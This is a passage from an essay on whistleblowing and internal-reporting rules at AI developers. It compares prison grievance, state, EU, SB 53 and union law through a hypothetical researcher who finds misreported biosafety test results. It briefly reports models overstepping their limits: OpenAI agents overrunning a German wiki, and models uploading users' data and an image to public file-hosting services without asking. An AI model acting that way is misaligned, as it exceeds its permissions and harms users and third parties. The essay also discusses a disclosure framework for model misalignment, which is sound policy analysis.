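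The review also found gaps in the policy. The policy describes no way for staff to reach the board committee if they disagree with an outcome, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It does not commit the company to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, although the law applies regardless. The promise not to retaliate may also be unenforceable where no statute backs it, because most American technology staff work at will.

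### Who decides what the public learns

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate process for reports that its models had misbehaved. That summer, outsiders had repeatedly learned of such incidents late. After the breach of Hugging Face in July, OpenAI agents were found to have overrun a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. The company had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident did not clearly fit either category.

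An internal-first rule would have been little use in the wiki case, because senior leaders already knew about the incident and the people who did not know were outside the company.

OpenAI confirmed the incident and promised a framework. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the steps.

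| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Someone reports a suspected case | Any employee |
| Review | Staff examine the case, which goes on one of three tracks | Safety and alignment teams |
| Publication, if the case is ready for disclosure | A public report within 6 business days | OpenAI |
| Publication after a minor investigation | A public report within 12 business days | OpenAI |
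| Publication after a larger investigation, usually of a complex case involving other organisations | A public report after a longer period, perhaps with an early notice | OpenAI |
| Disagreement | An employee whom colleagues have overruled asks for disclosure | Senior leadership |

Security, legal and other disclosure obligations can delay the details. The timetables for the two faster tracks are still far shorter than the months a prison grievance can take. OpenAI also intends to favour disclosure when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

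The decision to publish stays inside OpenAI. An employee who wants to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership, much as a federal prisoner's last appeal goes to the General Counsel of the Bureau of Prisons. If the leaders refuse, she has no further appeal under the framework. She could still go to a regulator under the policy on raising concerns, but if she told a journalist, OpenAI could treat it as a leak.

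The framework's first six reports, which OpenAI published with the announcement, show why outside deadlines might help. In one, models had uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services in October and January without asking the user. The public learned of the uploads about eleven and eight months later. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in all six reports within the previous six months, so it may have discovered some of it long after it happened. A company can also withdraw a voluntary process whenever it likes, and Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was making these disclosures voluntarily and that there was no industry-wide standard for them.

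### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on October 1, 2026, two weeks after the framework appeared. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the next day that an internal investigation had found they mishandled sensitive information. Some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

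In its first statement, OpenAI accused the researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). They replied on October 8 by posting a letter they had sent to OpenAI's leadership and safety oversight groups. The next morning the company wrote that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

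The researchers wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to it was his job.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said he was told that he had lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
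- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported this within minutes.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and cited the handling of information. Nobody disputes that the company had invited METR in. METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. The two sides disagree about what the researchers were allowed to share, and the public has seen neither the information nor the rules that applied to it. ABC News reported that OpenAI gave no more specific reason, and Korbak said the company had not given him further details either.

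Without those details, an outsider may be unable to tell whether an employee who shared information broke a rule. Suppose an evaluator asks a researcher for the logs of an incident, and she sends them. She was doing her job if her manager had approved sharing the logs, but if the manager had approved only a summary, she broke a rule, even if she meant well and the evaluator needed the logs.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns offers little protection to staff who speak to METR, because METR is neither an internal channel nor a public authority. The policy protects reports to government bodies and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The state laws that protect AI staff don't clearly cover reports to private evaluators either. The Right to Warn signatories wanted staff to be able to report to an independent expert body as well. Without such protection, staff who speak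 to an evaluator depend on the company's permission.

Both accounts could also be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about sensitive information, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because it disliked their contacts. A company that works with outside evaluators needs to control what they receive, since an evaluator's report could expose a customer's data or a security weakness. But it also needs staff to answer the evaluators' questions candidly, and staff may now hesitate to do so.

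The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already made employees less willing to disagree openly. Nobody has measured that effect, but it could occur even if the dismissals were justified, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke cannot be sure how to avoid breaking it themselves.

On October 12, Koch and two co-authors, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argued that the case showed the danger of letting companies police themselves. Koch leads the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so the article is advocacy. They note that on September 12 Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days later. They also note that OpenAI had by then published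 no further evidence for its account.

### Going to the board, and other internal alarms

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI followed a similar pattern, except that the employee had gone to the company's own board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect its models and algorithms from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. In an account collected in *OpenAI #8* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

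OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The main official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document he shared with outside researchers six months earlier. According to *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said the company also told him that it had dismissed him rather than warned him because of the security memo. Mowshowitz had seen no denial when he wrote in June 2024, but the next month OpenAI said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

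If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he was punished for going to the board, which Ganz and Koch would put in charge of internal channels. A board can protect a whistleblower only if managers cannot punish the employee for approaching it. The company cites a leak as the reason for his dismissal, while Aschenbrenner cites his warning. Both happened, so the case is hard to judge from outside, as the later dismissals are for the same reason.

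In another case, staff raised a concern internally without any known reprisal. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) reports that employees had raised concerns inside OpenAI about users who told ChatGPT of plans for real violence. The employees believed the company was failing to alert the police. The account relies on unnamed sources and gives little detail, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI responded. It does show how such concerns usually become public, through someone who was not supposed to talk about them.

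In this case, a delay of even a few hours could lead to deaths. Acknowledging a report within two days is quick for a complaint about expenses, but too slow if a user has described an attack planned for tomorrow. An employee would need either a manager with the authority to call the police immediately or the freedom to call them herself.

### What other developers disclose

Outsiders know much less about the other frontier developers. The next table shows what five of them had published by January 2026, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. The scores come from the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, and measure how clearly each company has stated that its confidentiality and non-disparagement terms cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.

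| Developer | Published policy on raising concerns | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | 7 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its own scaling policy, which sets its safety commitments | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | None | 7 |
| Meta | None | 0 |
| xAI | None | 0 |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also scored 0. A 0 means the company had not publicly disclosed any such protection, which does not prove that the company's contracts silence people. Anthropic earned full marks for an explicit statement. It had once used non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company had been removing those terms since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones.

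Outsiders could not then look up who receives a report at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, whether it can be anonymous, how long a response takes, whether the employee can appeal, or whether the company allows reports to regulators. Employees can presumably find out, but someone deciding where to work cannot compare the companies on these points. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous process whether or not they publish it, so a company without a published policy may still have a channel.

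Some companies are reluctant to discuss publishing their policies. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about it. Karl Koch told the site that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to have the policies published, although the group had offered to help. He did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

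A published policy also only describes how the channel should work. Koch's group calls for a second level of disclosure, with figures on how many people use a channel and what happens to their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer wrote in late 2025, and AIWI's review found no such commitment in the 2026 policy. According to the same review, SB 53 requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly reports on whistleblowing, but those reports go to people inside the company.

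### Why staff stay quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

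The question's wording limits what the 82% can show. It combined safety with capability and accuracy, so the figure could include people who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales figure as well as people who kept quiet about a dangerous model. It covered meetings, where colleagues and managers are listening, and not anonymous hotlines. A person who said nothing in a meeting may have written to a manager afterwards. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the safety staff of frontier developers. How far the result applies to those staff depends on whom the agency surveyed and how it found respondents.

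The reasons still matter because an anonymous hotline addresses only some of them. It may reassure an employee who fears for her reputation, provided few clues point to her, but it doesn't help one who thinks a scandal would reduce the value of her shares. Kokotajlo's equity shows how large that financial worry can be.

Other evidence suggests that employees who report internally risk retaliation. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who had reported internally brought over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that reporting internally does not guarantee protection from retaliation, but not that it is riskier than reporting externally. If nine out of ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would bring nine-tenths of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

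The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, goes further and advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those that company lawyers run. AIWI, more moderately, suggests that employees first ask whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of the problem, how the company has treated earlier complainants, and how independent the people handling reports are. It also urges them to see a lawyer before raising anything serious. Most safety worries are routine, and consulting a lawyer about each one would leave an employee little time for work, but she may not know in advance which one will turn into a dispute.

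The survey that Ganz and Koch cited suggests that staff at frontier AI companies don't necessarily trust the government either. An employee who distrusts both her managers and the authorities may tell no one, and a rule about whom to tell first would not change her mind.

### The concerns that companies fix

All this evidence probably makes internal channels look worse than they are. If a researcher tells her manager that a test environment is leaking and the manager fixes it that afternoon, journalists have no incident or dispute to write about. She may have a duty of confidentiality and has little reason to break it, and the company may prefer not to announce the fault. Dissatisfied employees, however, have a reason to seek attention. Transformer's writer, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, observes that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed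 before they approached the media.

The public record on AI developers contains few clear successes for internal channels. Balesni's work on monitoring comes close. By his account, he dealt directly with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment that mattered to safety, but he then lost his job. OpenAI's revision of its policy is a better example of quiet criticism producing a result, although the critics were outsiders. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision, so their feedback may have made little difference.

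There is also some evidence that open dissent need not end a career. Neel Nanda signed the public Right to Warn letter under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, and he still leads a research team there. But the letter was about general principles, and a complaint about a particular model might have annoyed the company more.

Reports published under OpenAI's misalignment framework could show outsiders some cases where the internal channel worked, if they included the fact that an employee had flagged the behaviour and what the company changed as a result. Outsiders would still miss the cases that the company decided not to publish, which would include any it had handled badly.

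Outsiders know more about how federal prisons handle grievances than about how AI developers handle safety concerns. The Bureau of Prisons released enough data for reporters to calculate how often it grants grievances and how often it rejects them on procedural grounds. Comparable figures from a developer would need to cover how many safety concerns staff raised, how long the answers took, how often the company changed something, and how many of the people who raised concerns were still employed a year later. A company could publish these figures without revealing a trade secret or naming anyone, provided there were enough reports to hide individuals. Until one does, a regulator that made internal reporting compulsory would be making employees use a process whose results only the company can see.

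## The prison rule applied to an AI safety report

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a large frontier developer tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. On day 0, she reads in the draft safety report that the model gave expert-level help in 2 of 100 trials, but her logs show 30. She tells her manager the same day. He answers that he left out 28 trials because the software that graded them was faulty, and that he will not change the report. She thinks the software worked. The company will release the model on day 14.

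The manager may be right. The researcher wants someone outside the company to check before the release, and she wants to keep her job.

### How soon she could tell a regulator

The PLRA restricts only lawsuits, but a PLRA-style rule for safety reports would make the researcher finish the company's whole procedure before telling a regulator. Suppose the company copies the federal prison timetable, with a site director, a division head and the general counsel as the three levels. If she files immediately at each level and each official takes the ordinary time to reply, she finishes on day 90. If they extend all their deadlines, she finishes on day 160. If the company agrees that her report is an emergency, the first reply comes by day 3 and she finishes on day 73, which is still 59 days after the release.

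She could also permanently lose protection during this process. The *BOP Administrative Remedy Process Explainer*, a guide to the federal rules, says that the informal attempt has no deadline for a reply, even though it uses up part of the prisoner's 20 days to file. If her manager kept promising to look again, she could miss her deadline. If a clerk was slow to log her filings, every later date would be pushed back.

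New York's rule would treat her much better, largely because her manager was blunt. The law excuses her from giving notice if she reasonably believes that her supervisor knows about the practice and will not correct it, so she could probably call the attorney general on day 0. If her manager had asked for a week to check the grading software, she would have had to give him a reasonable opportunity to correct the report, and a court might later decide that a week was reasonable. A manager can therefore delay her longer by stalling than by refusing. The company could also argue that the employer as a whole must have the opportunity to make the correction, and that she should have tried someone more senior.

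Under the EU directive, she could write to an authority on day 0, whatever her manager had answered. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the directive's scope, so she would keep her protection if she made a reasonable mistake about either. She would have the same protection if she wrote to an EU body such as the AI Office. The directive would not protect her if the misreporting plainly broke no rule that it covers. The authority has three months to give her a substantive response, so it could meet its deadline and still answer long after the release.

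The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets her tell the attorney general on day 0, but its protection has several conditions. She has to be a covered employee, as a safety tester probably is. If she reports a danger, it has to meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. A model's expert help with a biological weapon could meet that definition, but a misreported test of its medical advice probably could not.

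If she instead reports a false statement, the law exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exemption among the changes to the bill. The manager's account of the faulty software fits the exemption well. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but the company would argue that she no longer had it after hearing his explanation.

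Before day 14, she may have no false statement to report, because the company has not yet published the draft. Until then, she would do better to report the danger itself or a breach of the company's safety framework, which has to describe how the company reviews test results before deciding to release a model.

The table assumes that she files immediately and that no official replies early.

| Rule | Earliest protected report to a regulator | Where she could lose protection |
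|---|---|---|
| PLRA-style procedure | Day 90, or day 73 if the company accepts that it is an emergency; day 160 with every extension | A late or defective filing at any of three levels |
| New York's section 740 | Day 0 if the manager clearly refuses; otherwise after a "reasonable opportunity" of unknown length | A court decides that she did not wait long enough, or that he might have corrected the report |
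| EU directive | Day 0 | She had no reasonable grounds to think that EU rules covered the misreporting |
| SB 53 | Day 0 | Her job, the size of the danger, or the manager's good faith |

If the company fires her despite her protection from day 0, the value of that protection depends on the remedy. In California, she has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and has to consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking up. New York's law is less favourable to her. Section 740, as published by the New York State Senate, gives the employer a defence if it acted on other grounds, and lets a court order the employee to pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or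 fact.

### What AI staff have in common with prisoners

Everyone who would decide the researcher's complaint under the PLRA-style procedure works for the company she is complaining about. The last of them, the general counsel, would also be responsible for defending the company if she sued. They might still decide fairly, but she would have no way to make them do so.

The company controls the evidence too. A prisoner beaten by a guard is at least a witness to his own injury, and a doctor can examine him. The researcher's case depends on logs on her employer's servers, and the company can cut off her access in a minute. If she copies them, it can accuse her of mishandling confidential information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded from the October dismissals that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents.

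The company can also punish her and give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and neither can colleagues who are deciding whether to raise a concern.

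### Where the comparison breaks down

AI staff would handle a complicated procedure much better than most prisoners do. They can read a long policy, keep copies and pay a lawyer to check a form. Few would lose a claim for putting two complaints on one page. They can also resign, and many could find another job quickly. But resigning on day 1 would not stop the release, and it would end the researcher's access to the logs.

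Prisoners who complain may risk violence, which AI staff seldom have to fear from an employer, but AI staff can lose things that prisoners don't have. Gitau and colleagues note that an employee's equity may be worth several times her annual salary, because it vests on a schedule and she can sell it only at certain times. One court recently held that stock options are not wages, so she might not recover unvested equity even if she won a retaliation case. Some of her colleagues also depend on their employer for a visa. Requiring employees to report to the company first makes them identify themselves to the organisation that controls their savings and, for some, their right to stay in the country.

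A missed deadline also affects different people. Most prisoners who miss one lose only their own claims, but if the researcher misses one and keeps quiet, the loss falls on the public. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar point in *Marine Workers*, the union case. The labour board could not start cases itself and depended on individuals to bring them, so a union that punished a member for going to the board was obstructing public policy as well as a private claim. An AI regulator may have the power to start an investigation itself, but it is unlikely to ask about 28 missing trials unless someone tells it they are missing.

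Delay does more damage to a warning than to most lawsuits. A prisoner who wins damages a year late still gets the money. If a developer has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it) by day 90, a warning that day comes too late to prevent their spread, because nobody can recall the copies. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, a late warning still has some value, because the developer can withdraw the model or add safeguards. The closest prison cases are those in which the prisoner needed protection or treatment rather than money. John Dailey died of Covid while his grievance was pending, and a favourable decision two months later could not have helped him.

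SB 53's reporting deadlines for companies reflect this urgency. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must tell the state within 15 days. If someone is at imminent risk of being killed or badly hurt, it must alert an authority within 24 hours. It would be odd to make an employee wait 90 days when the developer may have only 24 hours.

### The four-month limit in union law

A four-month cap, like the one US labour law places on internal union procedures (29 U.S.C. 411(a)(4)), is a tested way to limit the delay. Since *Marine Workers*, courts and agencies have decided whether a member must wait at all.

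*Exhaustion of Intra-Union Remedies and Access to Public Tribunals* (Beaird and Player, 1974) reviewed the first fifteen years of cases. Courts generally enforced four months as a firm upper limit on internal appeals, whatever the union's constitution required. One union offered a member three routes of appeal, two of them quick, and argued that he had forfeited his rights by choosing the slow one. The court still let him sue after four months. The limit matters because internal appeals can last almost indefinitely. In another case, a plumber's final appeal was to a union convention that would not meet for five years.

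Courts also excused members from waiting the full four months when the union had no suitable remedy, when its officials had already made up their minds, when no decision was likely in time, or when the union had clearly violated the member's rights. In one case, a musician had urged members not to pay a union tax. The court excused him from appealing to the executive board, partly because the tax helped pay the board's salaries. Some courts also put the burden on the union to show that a remedy existed, so members did not have to search for one.

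The U.S. Supreme Court turned this approach into a short test in *Clayton v. UAW* (1981). A court can excuse a member from using the union's procedure if union officials are too hostile to give him a fair hearing, if the procedure can neither provide the full relief he seeks nor reopen his grievance, or if using it would cause unreasonable delay. The Court refused to require exhaustion in every case because members with good claims might exhaust "themselves and their resources" in procedures that could not help them. *Booth* held that the PLRA, by contrast, requires a prisoner to finish a procedure even if it cannot provide the relief he wants.

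The union rule has drawbacks too. A member could not be sure in advance that a court would excuse him from the union's procedure, because some courts rejected claims of futility from members who had not at least tried it. One appeals court compared the judge's discretion to "a lucky roll of dice" and refused to let a union expel members for guessing wrong. In *Thomas Hart v. Local Union 1292* (1974), the Second Circuit held that a member also had to pay a $50 deposit and finish his union appeal before a court would help him.

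Nobody seems to have counted how often the four-month rule defeats good claims. The closest figures are for a similar rule on complaints about union elections. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2026) explains that a member must first protest to the union, and may complain to the department after a final decision or after three months without one. The member then has one month to file.

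The Association for Union Democracy's *Election Complaints at the Labor Department* found that the department investigated an average of 132 elections a year from 2005 to 2017, and that 28 of these, or 21.4%, led to a new election. From 1966 to 1970, 42% of valid complaints led to one. Unions may have learned to run fairer elections, as supporters of an internal step would hope, but the department may also have become stricter about what counts as a serious violation.

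The U.S. Department of Labor does not publish how many complaints it turns away. One expert guessed that it sends about 100 letters a year dismissing complaints because the member filed late or had not used the union's procedure properly. If that is right, more than two-fifths of all complaints fail before anyone investigates them. This suggests that people can still lose on procedure even when the internal step has a time limit. They can also miss the one-month deadline for filing with the department afterwards. The four-month rule can work without such a deadline. The department's *A Complainant's Guide* says that members of unions with no private-sector workers may have to try the union for up to four months, but it sets no final date for them to complain to the department.

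### A shorter clock

Four months would be far too long for the researcher, who could not call a regulator until around day 120, a month later than under the prison procedure at its ordinary pace. That limit may suit a member who wants his job or back pay, but a limit for AI staff has to end before the harm could happen.

Suppose the law gave the company five days to respond. She could call the attorney general on day 5, with nine days left before the release. Before then, a colleague could rerun the 28 trials and perhaps show her that the manager was right. The five days should start when she tells anyone with authority to act. If they started when the company logged her report, the company could delay logging it. Once the five days end, she should have no deadline for reporting outside the company. She would also know exactly how long to wait, which she would not under New York's "reasonable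 opportunity" wording.

But even five days is too long if she finds the problem the night before the release. The duty would have to end at the release or after five days, whichever came first, and a company could still move the release to an earlier date.

### Telling both at once

If the researcher told her manager and the attorney general on the same day, the state could ask the company to preserve the logs while the company corrected the report. This would add little risk of exposing her, because the manager already knows who found the discrepancy. An employee who has told nobody could lose her anonymity by telling her manager, so simultaneous reporting works better if it is optional.

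Companies would worry about leaks. California has reduced that risk by exempting employees' reports under SB 53 from public records requests. Before passing a report to another part of government, the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. An early report to the state therefore need not become public, and an official who finds the manager's explanation convincing can drop the matter.

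### An independent recipient

A company could also hand complaints to outsiders. The car workers' union in *Clayton* let members take their final appeal to a Public Review Board of "impartial persons of good public repute" who were not members or employees of the union. Clifford Clayton, who had been fired, accepted that he could have had an impartial hearing. But the union could not give him his job back or reopen his grievance, because the 15-working-day deadline for arbitration had passed. The Court therefore excused him, by five votes to four, from using the union's appeals procedure.

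An independent recipient at an AI developer would have the same problem if it could only write to the chief executive. To help the researcher, it would need to see the logs within days and have the power to delay the release or tell a regulator. The EU directive lets an outside firm run a company's internal channel, which may protect the reporter's identity better, but the firm still depends on the company for its fee. SB 53 takes a smaller step by letting a company withhold an internal complaint from a director or officer accused in it.

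The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers a voluntary service, Third Opinion, that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask whether a grading fault like the one her manager describes would justify leaving out 28 trials. The answer might keep her from raising a false alarm, but it could depend on details she is not free to share.

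### Certification by a regulator

The law could require employees to use a company's channel only if a regulator had inspected and certified it. The 1980 prison law worked roughly like this, since judges could pause a suit only where the grievance system met federal standards. Certification would give companies a reason to improve their channels. Employees could also look up whether a channel was certified instead of having to predict what a court would think of it. Union election law, by contrast, requires a member to write to the union's officers even if the union has no protest procedure, and the member may have to wait three months for an answer.

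The inspector would have to look at results as well as rules. Federal prisons have detailed written deadlines but formally grant less than 2% of grievances. A certificate based on a company's policy would be weak evidence of how its managers treat people who use it. The regulator would need figures on response times and outcomes, which developers do not publish. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed under SB 53. That summary will not cover complaints that stayed inside companies, so the regulator would have to collect those figures itself.

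### Exceptions for danger and futility

Any of these designs could let an employee skip the internal step when the danger is urgent or the step is pointless. The test in *Clayton* would suit AI staff fairly well. The researcher could ask whether the people handling her complaint are hostile, whether they have the power to correct the report, and whether they would decide before day 14. But a judge applies the test after the employee has skipped the step, so an exception has to protect anyone whose belief was reasonable at the time, including a belief that the danger was serious.

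If exceptions let an employee skip internal reporting whenever she reasonably fears serious harm, retaliation or a useless response, an internal-first rule will mostly cover routine complaints, such as a missing signature on a test record. Requiring employees to report those internally first does little harm, but most would do so without the rule.
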